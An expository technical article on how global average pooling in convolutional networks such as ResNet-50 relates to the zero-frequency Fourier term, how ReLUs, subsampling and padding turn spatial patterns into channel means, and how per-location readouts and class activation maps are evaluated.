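# Where class information sits in a convolutional network's feature maps before global average pooling

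## Feature maps, global average pooling and the zero-frequency term

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by sliding small learned filters over it, then sliding more filters over the results, through many layers. Each filter produces a *channel*, a two-dimensional grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each location. The channels that a layer produces for one image are called that layer's *feature maps*. To turn these grids into a single answer such as "tabby cat", most convolutional classifiers replace each channel of the last layer with its mean over all locations (*global average pooling*), then score each class by a weighted sum of the means.

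In this design, the information that decides the class could lie in a few locations, in a few channels, or in the pattern a channel makes across the grid. Finding out which mostly requires experiments, but part of the question has an exact answer at the last step.

The running example is ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of the network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 locations. These 100,352 numbers are the *final feature maps*. Pooling averages each channel, which gives a *pooled vector* of 2,048 means. The *linear head* uses this vector to compute 1,000 class scores, or *logits*, and a softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. Softmax preserves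 order, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

Each block of the network ends with a *ReLU*, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Every number in the final feature maps is therefore zero or positive.

### Why the networks average

Older classifiers flattened the last feature maps into one long vector and passed it to fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. One such layer with 1,000 outputs would need about 100 million weights on ResNet-50's final maps. After pooling, the head needs about two million because the network learns weights only on the channels and not on each pixel, as *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) describes.

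Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed global average pooling in *Network In Network*. They argued that fully connected layers overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of the training images, and depend heavily on dropout, which sets a random half of the activations to zero during training. Averaging has no parameters, so that layer cannot overfit. It also sums over locations, which should make the network less sensitive to where the object is in the picture.

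They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, by giving the same network three different endings. The test error was 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% with a fully connected layer and dropout, and 10.41% with global average pooling. On a more conventional convolutional network, pooling again beat the plain fully connected layer (16.46% against 17.56%) but did worse than the fully connected layer with dropout (15.99%). Lin and colleagues suggested that pooling is too demanding for ordinary convolutional layers, which then have to produce usable class maps on their own.

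*Wise-SrNet* (2021) argues that averaging discards image information and lowers accuracy, and that the loss grows with the grid, since the mean of a 7 by 7 channel summarises 49 values and the mean of a 16 by 16 channel summarises 256. Averaging can still help despite this loss if a layer that took the full maps as input would overfit badly enough.

Lin and colleagues' second reason for using global average pooling was interpretability. Their last layer had one map per class, and the mean of each map went into the softmax with no linear head in between. They therefore described the maps as "confidence maps" for the categories, meaning that the car map would be high wherever the network had found a car. To check this, they displayed the strongest 10% of activations for some test images. These fell roughly on the object, most clearly for structured objects such as a car.

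This is suggestive, but it rests on selected pictures, with no measurement of how much the high values overlap the object. Training also doesn't require them to overlap. The loss depends on each map only through its mean, so it would have been the same if the car map had the same total activation concentrated in an empty corner. If the high values do fall on the object, the reason must be the convolutions, whose response at a location depends on the part of the image around it. ResNet-50 also lacks the one-to-one correspondence between maps and classes, because each of its 1,000 classes has a weight on every one of the 2,048 channels.

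### The mean is one Fourier coefficient

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a channel A with H rows and W columns, the coefficient at frequency (u, v) is

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ A(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux/H + vy/W)),

where x runs from 0 to H − 1 and y from 0 to W − 1. The index u counts the cycles that the wave completes down the grid, and v counts the cycles across it. The full set of coefficients determines the channel exactly, so the transform by itself loses nothing.

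Now put u = 0 and v = 0. The exponent vanishes, every exponential equals 1, and

F(0, 0) = Σₓ Σᵧ A(x, y),

mean of A = F(0, 0) / (HW).

The mean of a channel is F(0, 0) divided by HW, which is 49 in ResNet-50. Engineers call F(0, 0) the *zero-frequency term* or the DC term, after direct current, the part of an electrical signal that does not oscillate. Every other wave completes a whole number of cycles over the grid, so its peaks and troughs cancel and it contributes nothing to the mean.

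Subtracting a channel's mean from every location leaves the *spatial remainder*, which consists of exactly the non-zero frequencies. A 7 by 7 channel has 49 degrees of freedom, one for the mean and 48 for the remainder. Across ResNet-50's channels, pooling keeps 2,048 dimensions and drops 98,304.

Several authors have arrived at this identity for different purposes. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FcaNet*, prove it for the cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses real cosines, and conclude that pooling keeps only the lowest frequency. They study channel attention, a mechanism that rescales each channel by a learned factor, but their proof uses the same step. *Deep Residual Learning in the JPEG Transform Domain* (2018) gives perhaps the most concrete version. JPEG files store blocks of an image as cosine coefficients, and a network can compute directly on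 these coefficients. Once each channel in such a network has shrunk to one block, global average pooling requires no averaging, because the program only has to read one stored number per channel. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, makes the same identification for ResNet-50's pooling layer.

ResNet-50's final values are never negative, so a channel's mean and remainder cannot vary independently. Each coefficient F(u, v) is a sum of the channel's values, each multiplied by a complex number of length 1, so its magnitude cannot exceed F(0, 0). A channel with a mean of zero is zero everywhere and has no pattern. Lowering a channel's mean while keeping its remainder can push some locations below zero, which gives an *off-distribution state*, meaning one that no real image would produce.

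### What the head can and cannot respond to

Write m_k for the mean of channel k. The logit of class c is

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck m_k,

where w_ck is the weight that connects channel k to class c, b_c is a constant for the class, and the sum runs over all 2,048 channels. Nothing else about the final feature maps enters the formula.

Suppose a channel in a network's last layer has 2 by 2 locations. For one image, it has a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For another, it has a 1 in all four places. The Fourier coefficients are 4, 4, 4 and 4 for the first map, and 4, 0, 0 and 0 for the second. The zero-frequency term, listed first, is the same for both, so both maps have a mean of 1.

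Suppose the second channel has a mean of 2 in both images. If the class "cat" has the constant 0.2 and the weights 1.5 and −0.5, its logit is 0.2 + 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.7. If "dog" has the constant 0 and the weights −1 and 0.8, its logit is −1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6. Both images get these logits, so the network classifies both as "cat" by a margin of 0.1. A fully connected layer could distinguish the images, since a weight of 1 on the top left corner and 0 elsewhere would give 4 for the spiked map and 1 for the flat one.

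In general, any change made immediately before pooling that preserves every channel's mean leaves every logit, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Examples include independently shuffling the 49 values in each of the 2,048 channels, replacing every value with its channel's mean, and moving all of a channel's activation to one corner. The result follows from algebra and holds for every image and any weights, trained or random. If an experiment shows a changed prediction, the cause is a rounding error or a bug.

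By the same formula, raising channel k by one unit at any one location changes z_c by w_ck / (HW). One location can still matter more than another for a given image, but only because its values are larger or come from different channels. Because averaging and the head are both linear, scoring each location with the head first and then averaging the scores (a *dense readout*) gives the same result.

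### Where the identity stops

The argument applies only to the input of the pooling layer. It fails one block earlier, because convolutions and a ReLU still stand between the edited maps and the average. Moving values around at that point changes the sums that reach the ReLU, which affects which of them it sets to zero and therefore the final means. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) show in *DC is all you need* that a ReLU turns oscillations in a signal into a constant component, so a pattern that pooling would have removed at one layer can reach the head through the next.

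The formula for the logit also assumes that only a linear layer follows the pooling. Some networks first normalise the pooled vector, for instance by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The logits still depend only on the channel means, so changes that preserve the means still don't affect them, but the logits are no longer linear in the means. Doubling one channel's mean changes the divisor, which rescales every other channel's contribution, so one can no longer work out a channel's contribution from its weight.

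Normalising before pooling is a bigger change. According to Yıldırım, GFNet, a network that filters its features in the frequency domain, normalises them, averages over locations, and then applies the head. If the normalisation works on each location separately, the means of the original channels no longer determine the output.

When a network normalises each location across channels before pooling, the channel means before normalisation don't determine the pooled values. With two channels, normalisation sends the larger value at each location to 1 and the smaller to −1. If the first channel holds 3, 1, 2 at three locations and the second holds 0, 2, 4, both means are 2, and the first channel averages −1/3 after normalisation. If the channels instead hold 3, 2, 1 and 0, 1, 5, both means are still 2, but the first channel averages +1/3 after normalisation. In such a network, the identity between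 global average pooling and the zero-frequency term applies only to the normalised maps.

Global average pooling erases the spatial arrangement within each channel, but the pooled vector can still carry spatial information if different channels respond to different places. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network, with global average pooling as its last layer, to identify the cell. The network was right 100% of the time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. A channel that responds only when the picture is in the top left cell has a high mean only in that case, so its mean indicates the position even though averaging ignores position. Because the network was trained for this task, the perfect score shows that a pooled vector can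 hold position information, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier keeps.

### Present, decodable and used

The claim that class information "is in" part of a network can mean three things. The information is *present* if that part of the network's state varies systematically with the class, so that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the class from it better than chance. It is *decodable* if a specified kind of model can recover it on new images. This model is usually a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal states. The information is *used* if the network's own output depends on it.

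Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the last distinction one of their five principles for research on the inner workings of networks, and they take it partly from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise the object. There is a similar gap in artificial networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and then measures the network's behaviour. In those tests, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the behaviour depended on that information.

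A probe can decode information that the network's head doesn't use, and the final feature maps are an unusually clear example. A researcher could subtract each channel's mean and train a probe on the spatial remainder alone. If the probe predicted the class correctly, the remainder would contain decodable class information. The head would still not use that information for any image, because the logits depend only on the channel means. This follows from the formula for the logit, and probing could not establish it.

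Qin and colleagues added channel attention to a trained ResNet-50, computed the attention from only one of 49 frequencies at a time, and trained each version for 20 more epochs. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 75.72% for the highest frequency to 76.69% for the lowest, and nearly all the others were within half a percentage point of the best. They take this as a sign that the other frequencies work well too. However, the result is limited evidence about class information, because the attention mechanism only rescales channels and the complete maps still pass through the network whichever frequency is used.

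*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows the mismatch in both directions. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and carries a vector, or token, for each patch, plus one extra token for classification. Huang and Chang probed the tokens and also performed *transplants*, in which they replaced part of the internal state for one image with the same part from another and checked whether the predicted count changed with it.

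Transplanting the tokens of object patches flipped the prediction in the middle layers but not in the final layers, even though probes decoded the count from these tokens much better in the final layers, with over 90% accuracy. The evidence comes from one trained model and 20 image pairs, but the final-layer result is expected from the network's design. As Yıldırım points out for a similar transformer, the head reads only the classification token, so late changes to the patch tokens can leave the prediction unchanged. Patch tokens after the last layer are like the spatial remainder before pooling, in that the head uses neither.

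The logits do not depend equally on everything in the pooled vector. ResNet-50's head maps 2,048 means to 1,000 logits, so the pooled vector can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A channel with a large weight can also do little to separate one image from another. If its mean is nearly the same for every image, it adds nearly the same amount to a class's logit each time and behaves like part of the constant b_c. The effect of *ablation*, the removal of a channel's contribution, then depends on the replacement value. Setting the channel to zero shifts the logits, perhaps by enough to change predictions, while setting it to its average over many images changes almost nothing.

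## How a spatial pattern becomes a channel average

Because the head depends only on channel means, a spatial pattern can affect the predicted class only if an earlier layer has turned it into a difference in those means. For example, a zebra's stripes must raise or lower the average of some final channel. The only operations in a convolutional network that can do this are those whose output means depend on something besides their input means.

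### Convolution and batch normalisation

Suppose that a convolution has wrap-around borders, so that a filter sliding off the right edge of the grid continues at the left edge. Every input value then meets every filter weight exactly once. If the output channel B comes from input channels A_k, through filters whose weights sum to S_k, plus a constant b, then adding up all the outputs gives

mean of B = b + Σ_k S_k · (mean of A_k).

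The result no longer depends on how the values are arranged inside each A_k. In Fourier terms, the convolution multiplies the coefficient at each frequency by a number that depends on the filter, without mixing frequencies. The magnitude of that number is the filter's *gain* at that frequency.

*Batch normalisation* subtracts an average from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are constants after training, so the layer rescales and shifts the channel's mean just as it does each value in the channel. Skip connections in ResNet-50 add a block's input to its output, so the channel means add too.

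A network with only these operations before global average pooling would compute its logits from just the mean red, green and blue of the image, however many layers it had. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, reach a similar limit with a statistical argument. If the patterns of a class are equally likely to appear anywhere, the average image of that class is one flat colour. A linear classifier on the pixels can then distinguish classes only by their average colours, which are often the same.

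### The mean that a ReLU creates

The row (1, −1, 1, −1) has a mean of 0. A ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a mean of 0.5. A row of four zeros also has a mean of 0, but the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the two rows now have different means.

The general rule follows from writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2:

mean of ReLU(x) = ½ (mean of x + mean of |x|).

The mean of |x| depends on how the values vary around zero, which is how the pattern affects the channel average. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, has a similar effect. The larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2, so replacing each value with the larger of itself and its neighbour raises the mean by half the average absolute difference between neighbours. For example, the row (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which raises its mean from 0 to 1.

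*Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) reports the effect from plots of sine waves, where a ReLU adds a zero-frequency term and waves at even multiples of the original frequency. Kechris and colleagues derive it for any sum of cosines. They write |x| as √(x²) and expand x² into a constant P, equal to half the sum of the squared amplitudes, plus waves at doubled frequencies and at sums and differences of the original ones. This gives x² = P(1 + m), where m contains all the waves. They then expand the square root in powers of m, using a scaling factor to make the series converge. Although m averages to zero, m² does not, so the higher powers also contribute to the mean.

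For a single wave with amplitude 1, P is 0.5. The leading term of the ReLU's mean is √P/2, or about 0.354, and the later terms lower the total to 1/π, or about 0.318.

The mean after a ReLU depends on how the waves line up as well as on their amplitudes. For example, cos t + cos 3t and cos t − cos 3t contain the same two frequencies at the same amplitudes, but their means after a ReLU are about 0.39 and 0.42. The paper's appendix overstates its result when it concludes that the mean depends only on the amplitudes.

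### A classifier with one untrained filter

With a single wave, the calculation is short. A filter with gain b turns cos(2πft) into a wave of the same frequency with amplitude b. The ReLU keeps the positive half of each cycle, and the average over a full cycle is

(1/2π) ∫ b cos θ dθ = b/π,

where θ runs from −π/2 to π/2. Kechris and colleagues give the same result. Mallat, Zhang and Rochette (2018), in *Phase Harmonic Correlations and Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already obtained the factor 1/π for a ReLU, and 2/π for the absolute value. The formula assumes a continuous wave. The row (1, −1, 1, −1) gave 0.5 because it has only two samples per cycle and they fall exactly on the peak and the trough.

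The mean varies with frequency because the gain does. Kechris and colleagues used this to build a classifier for three classes of one-dimensional signals. They drew each signal's frequency from a normal distribution centered on 3, 5 or 10 cycles per second, with a spread of 0.1. Their untrained network has one filter with two random weights, a ReLU and global average pooling. It outputs one number per signal, and a plot shows the three classes at three different levels. The paper gives no accuracy for this network, and someone would still have to choose the thresholds between the levels.

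Almost any filter would have worked. For weights w₀ and w₁ and a signal with r samples per second, the squared gain at frequency f is w₀² + w₁² + 2w₀w₁ cos(2πf/r). The cosine falls steadily as f goes from 0 to r/2, so the three frequencies get different gains unless one of the weights is zero. For example, with weights of 1 and −1 and 50 samples per second, the means are about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.37.

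All the signals also have the same amplitude. A wave at 3 cycles per second with twice the amplitude would have a mean of 0.24 in this example and would seem to have a higher frequency than the wave at 5 cycles. A second filter with different gains could distinguish the two waves, but real images contain many waves at once, and their strengths change with lighting and contrast. The experiment shows that a mean can encode frequency, but it is very weak evidence about what a trained image network does.

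Kechris and colleagues also trained small networks on the same kind of signals and repeated the experiment 100 times. A network without ReLUs in its convolutional layers trained more easily when they added a constant to each input signal. They infer that the means created by ReLUs help a network find a solution close to its random starting weights. However, the constants were 1, 2 and 3 for the three classes, so the added constant was effectively the label and would be expected to make training easier.

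As evidence from a real application, they plotted activations from the first two of three blocks in a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. The zero-frequency term was prominent throughout. Trained networks evidently produce these means, at least on one-dimensional signals, but the plots don't show that the heart-rate estimate depends on them.

### Scattering transforms

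Applying a second ReLU directly after the first changes nothing, because no negative values remain. A convolution between them can bring negative values back, and the second ReLU can then turn more of the spatial pattern into a channel mean. Mallat and his collaborators had worked out this alternation of filters and nonlinearities earlier, in the theory of scattering transforms.

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) starts from wavelets, which are filters shaped like a short burst of waves. Because a wavelet's weights sum to zero, its response to any image has a mean of zero. The mean remains zero after any further linear operation that commutes with translation, meaning that shifting the image before or after the operation gives the same result. A useful average therefore requires a nonlinearity before the averaging.

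They then require the nonlinearity to commute with small deformations of the image as well as with shifts, so it must act on each value separately. They also require it to preserve the signal's total energy and never increase the distance between two signals. This leaves the modulus, which is the absolute value for real numbers and the length for complex ones. Each of their first-order coefficients is the average modulus of one wavelet's response.

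Averaging the modulus of the wavelet responses also discards its spatial arrangement. To recover some of it, the scattering transform applies a second set of wavelets to the modulus before averaging, takes the modulus again, and averages the result to get second-order coefficients. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images with the same first-order coefficients. Their second-order coefficients differ because the wavelet responses are sparser in one image than in the other.

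Guth and colleagues connect this to networks with ReLUs. Shifting a wave changes its *phase*, its position along the cycle, but not its amplitude. Taking the modulus of a complex wavelet's response discards the phase, which they call "phase collapse". A group of real filters followed by ReLUs can do nearly the same. If four copies of a filter are spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, the sum of their ReLU outputs, suitably scaled, is between 0.79 and 1.11 times the modulus.

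Some nonlinearities leave an oscillation's mean at zero. Soft thresholding, for example, moves each value towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 0.5, it turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the mean is still 0. Soft thresholding therefore gave Guth and colleagues a way to test whether losing phase matters for classification.

One network uses fixed wavelets for all its spatial filtering and learns only 1 by 1 convolutions, which mix channels at each location. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on its last layer had an error of 11.7% with the modulus and 36.7% with soft thresholding, which keeps the phase. Three other nonlinearities that keep the phase had errors between 38.5% and 40.7%. When the layers also passed on the wavelet responses with their phases intact, the errors fell to 7.7% with the modulus and 22.5% with soft thresholding.

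On ImageNet, the version with the modulus and these extra connections had an error of 30.1%, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Without the connections, its error was 35.9%. Discarding all phases at every layer therefore lowers accuracy, and Guth and colleagues think the phases provide useful information about location.

This is much better evidence than the sine-wave classifier, since it comes from photographs and compares nonlinearities within one design. But the network was designed around wavelets, and a standard ResNet could reach the same accuracy in another way. Yıldırım's interventions suggest that in ResNet-50 the class information moves into the channel means only in the last few blocks.

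### Subsampling and borders

*Subsampling* by a factor s keeps every s-th value and drops the rest. The row (1, −1, 1, −1) has mean 0. A ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 1, 0), which has mean 0.5, and subsampling with s = 2 then gives (1, 1), which has mean 1. Subsampling the original row without the ReLU also gives (1, 1).

To see which frequencies can do this, take a row x with N values, where N is a multiple of s, and let X(k) be its Fourier coefficients. The subsampled row is y(m) = x(sm), for m from 0 to N/s − 1. Writing x as a sum of its waves gives

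Σ_m y(m) = (1/N) Σ_k X(k) · Σ_m exp(2πikm / (N/s)).

If k is a multiple of N/s, every exponential in the inner sum equals 1 and the sum is N/s. For any other k, the exponentials are evenly spaced around a circle and cancel. Dividing by the N/s values in y leaves

mean of y = (1/N) [X(0) + X(N/s) + X(2N/s) + … + X((s − 1)N/s)].

Frequencies at multiples of N/s thus fold into frequency zero. In the example, N/s is 2. The original row has X(0) = 0 and X(2) = 4, so the subsampled row has a mean of 1. After the ReLU, X(0) and X(2) are both 2, and the subsampled mean is again 1.

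This folding is called *aliasing*. Subsampling makes waves of different frequencies indistinguishable. In two dimensions, each coefficient after subsampling is the average of s² coefficients before it (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021, *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*). When a layer halves the height and width, the frequencies that fold into zero are (H/2, 0), (0, W/2) and (H/2, W/2). These are horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and a checkerboard, all repeating every two locations. The last halving in ResNet-50 reduces the grid from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7.

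Subsampling is linear but does not commute with translation, so Bruna and Mallat's argument does not apply to it. Shifting the row by one place gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which subsamples to (−1, −1), with a mean of −1. The average over the two starting positions is 0, the mean of the original row, and the same holds for any row and any s. If a pattern's position varies at random between images, the contribution from subsampling averages out. The ReLU's contribution is 0.5 for both positions, so it is a more reliable sign that the pattern is present.

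Networks usually subsample with a *strided convolution*, which moves the filter several locations at a time. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) explains that this is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling. The filter can therefore remove frequencies that would cause aliasing before the subsampling happens. For example, a filter that averages two neighbours has a gain of zero for (1, −1, 1, −1). For the same reason, average pooling over windows that don't overlap leaves the overall mean unchanged. A 1 by 1 convolution has the same gain at every frequency, so it cannot selectively remove any.

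Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba say that ReLUs, subsampling and max pooling can cause aliasing, and that batch normalisation and unstrided convolutions cannot. The same three operations can turn a spatial pattern into a channel mean, although a ReLU does so even in a finely sampled wave where nothing aliases. Unstrided convolutions can also do so at the borders, because ResNet-50 pads its grids with zeros instead of wrapping them around, so some filter weights fall on the padding and are never applied to the values at the edge.

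For a filter with weights (a, b, c), which multiply a value's left neighbour, the value itself and its right neighbour, the outputs sum to

(a + b + c) Σₙ x(n) − a · x(N − 1) − c · x(0).

The last two terms depend on the values at the ends of the row, not just on its mean. A filter that adds each value to its left neighbour turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0, 0, 0) with wrap-around borders and into (1, 0, 0, 0), whose mean is 0.25, with zero padding. The effect is small on a large grid, but 24 of the 49 locations in a 7 by 7 grid are on the border.

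### Aliasing in trained networks

A trained network could in principle learn filters that prevent aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön checked whether this happens in ResNet-34, another relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. At each of the seven points where the network subsamples, they compared the Fourier coefficients before and after, and counted a contribution as significant if it exceeded a threshold, such as a tenth of the largest coefficient. About half of the coefficients after subsampling were aliased. In most of these, several frequencies had added together, which makes them harder to separate again. Aliasing was more common in the later layers.

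The proportion was almost identical for images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly, so aliasing by itself doesn't explain the errors. It may not lose much information either, since other channels can preserve what one channel loses. In a separate task, Ribeiro and Schön trained a 20-layer ResNet to distinguish 400 frequencies in noisy 32 by 32 images. It was 99.2% accurate even though more than half of its intermediate coefficients were aliased. With more noise, widening the networks helped but adding layers didn't, which fits the idea that the network compares channels.

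*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) tested the effect of aliasing in ResNet-18, where three skip connections subsample through 1 by 1 convolutions, which cannot filter spatially. Blurring the inputs to these convolutions and retraining did not significantly change accuracy on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs. In a similar network with fixed spatial filters, the same change raised accuracy from 72.40% to 80.66%. Learned filters apparently can compensate for the aliasing in the skip connections, at least on this dataset.

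Two studies differ on how much aliasing contributes to a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause the network to misclassify them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found that networks with less aliasing were more robust to such changes on CIFAR-10 and on a small version of ImageNet. Ribeiro and Schön saw only a slight increase in aliasing under attack and doubted that it was the main weakness. Both results could be right, because an attacker can exploit frequencies that already fold without increasing their number. But the modifications that reduced aliasing also blurred the feature maps and changed the ReLU, so the gain in robustness may have had other causes.

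More recent work mostly measures aliasing or tries to suppress it. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) finds that some normalisation layers create higher frequencies than the grid can represent. Dividing each location by its own standard deviation multiplies one spatial pattern by another and so creates new frequencies, which batch normalisation with stored constants cannot do. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) relates aliasing in strided convolutions to numerical stability, using one-dimensional filters. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) replaces ordinary subsampling with subsampling that removes high frequencies first.

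Removing high frequencies can discard useful detail. *Layerwise Tunable Lifting Scheme for the Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cracked surface, where keeping only the low frequencies erases most of the cracks. The paper instead proposes a wavelet step that adjusts the low and high frequencies separately and allows exact reconstruction. A ReLU before the blur could also preserve some of this detail by turning it into a local average that survives the blur.

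*Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines an *aliasing ratio*, the share of a feature map's power at frequencies too high to survive subsampling. This ratio is a poor guide to how aliasing affects channel means, because few frequencies alias directly to zero frequency, which determines the mean. When a 14 by 14 grid is subsampled to 7 by 7, only three of its 195 non-zero frequencies do. The others that alias land on non-zero frequencies, and they can affect the final mean only if a later ReLU, another subsampling step or a zero-padded border shifts them to zero frequency.

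## Classifying each location before averaging

Each location in ResNet-50's final feature maps has one number per channel, as does the pooled vector, so the linear head can score each location separately. This gives a 7 by 7 grid of scores for each class, which shows how much each location adds to the image's score.

### Exchanging the head and the average

Write A_k(l) for the value of channel k at location l, and N for the number of locations. At location l, the head gives class c the *local logit*

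s_c(l) = b_c + Σ_k w_ck A_k(l).

The average of the local logits is

(1/N) Σ_l s_c(l) = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · (1/N) Σ_l A_k(l) = b_c + Σ_k w_ck m_k = z_c,

which is the image's logit. The derivation only swaps two sums and uses the fact that the average of N copies of b_c is b_c. It works for logits but not for probabilities, since softmax is not linear.

As with Lin and colleagues' confidence maps, training constrains only the average of the local logits, so experiments are needed to tell whether a high local logit for "cat" falls on the cat.

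### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the identity to map the evidence for each class separately. Their *class activation map* for class c is Σ_k w_ck A_k(l), which is the local logit without the constant. They set the constant to zero because it had little effect on accuracy. They then enlarged the map to the image's size to see which regions raised the class's score.

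To measure whether these regions contain the object, they adapted three older networks. In each one, they replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolution of 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the network further on ImageNet. They then kept the locations above 20% of each map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The benchmark allows five guesses per image, and a guess counts as correct only if both its class and its box are correct.

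The adapted version of GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9% on the test images, which fell to 37.1% after Zhou and colleagues refined the rule for choosing boxes. Among networks trained with boxes, the older AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet had 26.7%. The adapted network was trained without boxes, so its high local scores must have coincided with the objects fairly often. This is much stronger evidence than the pictures Lin and colleagues selected.

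They also trained a version that took each channel's maximum instead of its mean. Its classification error was almost the same (35.6%, against 35.0% for averaging), but its localisation error on the validation images was higher (45.3% against 43.0%). Their explanation is that every part of the object that responds raises the mean, while the maximum depends only on the strongest part. The difference is small and was measured on one network design.

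A finer grid seems to matter more. The original GoogLeNet classified better than the adapted one but had a localisation error of 49.3%, which the paper attributes to its coarser grid. ResNet-50's grid is also coarse, with one location for every 32 by 32 pixels.

### Labelling every location

The dense readout computes the local logits of all classes and labels each location with the class whose logit is highest. The constants b_c can affect the label because they shift the logits of the classes relative to one another. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied this readout to five trained ImageNet classifiers, all with 7 by 7 grids. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional, Swin-B is a transformer, and MaxViT-B combines convolutions with attention, which transformers use to exchange information between locations.

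ImageNet's validation images come with boxes around the labelled objects. Karjauv counted a location as foreground if any pixel of a box fell in its 32 by 32 square, and as background otherwise. Each network processed three versions of every image: the original, one with everything outside the boxes covered, and one with everything inside them covered. The table shows how often, in percent, the correct class scored highest.

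| Network | Whole image | At least one foreground location | Share of foreground locations | At least one background location | At least one background location, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
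| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

Karjauv also tested the networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of these images correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one location in 38.9% of them. ImageNet-A has no bounding boxes, so a correct prediction at any of the 49 locations counted. Karjauv interprets the gap as a sign that averaging causes many of the errors, even though the grid still contains evidence for the correct class.

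### The value of one correct location

At least one location can be classified correctly in 94.3% of images even if no single location is reliable. If each foreground location were correct 33.7% of the time, independently of the others, an object covering seven locations would have at least one correct label in 1 − 0.663⁷ = 94.4% of images. Neighbouring locations are not independent, so the effective number of independent chances is smaller than the number of locations.

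Another of Karjauv's experiments shows how lenient the measure is. A ResNet-18 with a linear head classified 52.8% of foreground locations correctly, and 87.3% of images had at least one correct foreground location. After retraining with a three-layer nonlinear head, only 16.3% of foreground locations were correct, but 83.4% of images still had at least one.

The 38.9% result lacks a control for wrong classes. If 49 independent locations had random labels from 1,000 classes, a given class would appear somewhere in about 5% of images, so random labeling can't explain 38.9%. But a classifier's mistakes are not random. For example, a photograph of one dog breed may produce the labels of several others. A suitable control would choose a plausible wrong class for each image, such as the one the network most often confuses with the right class, and count how often it comes first at any location.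 If that happened in 35% of the ImageNet-A images, the 38.9% would be weak evidence of recognition.

Karjauv has no such control. The same problem affects a comparison with a later set of ImageNet labels that lists several valid classes per image. ResNet-50's single prediction matched one of these labels in 86.1% of images, and the labels in its grid included 92.0% of all valid labels. But the grid can contain up to 49 different labels, and the measure does not penalize wrong ones.

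The image-level ranking of classes provides a partial check. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among ResNet-50's five highest image logits 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than it ranked first in at least one foreground location. The same is true of the other four networks. The top five classes from the averaged logits therefore include the correct class about as often as the top classes from all the foreground locations do.

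On ImageNet-A, the grid does better, with 38.9% against 24.8% for the five highest image logits. But the grid may contain more than five different labels, so a fairer test would use as many of the highest image logits as there are distinct labels in the grid.

The 38.9% is also an upper bound on the accuracy of some alternatives to averaging. Suppose the network, without retraining, predicted the class with the highest local logit anywhere in the grid. That class ranks first at the location where the logit occurs, so this rule could be right for at most 38.9% of the images. Its accuracy could be much lower, because it has to choose a location without using the correct label.

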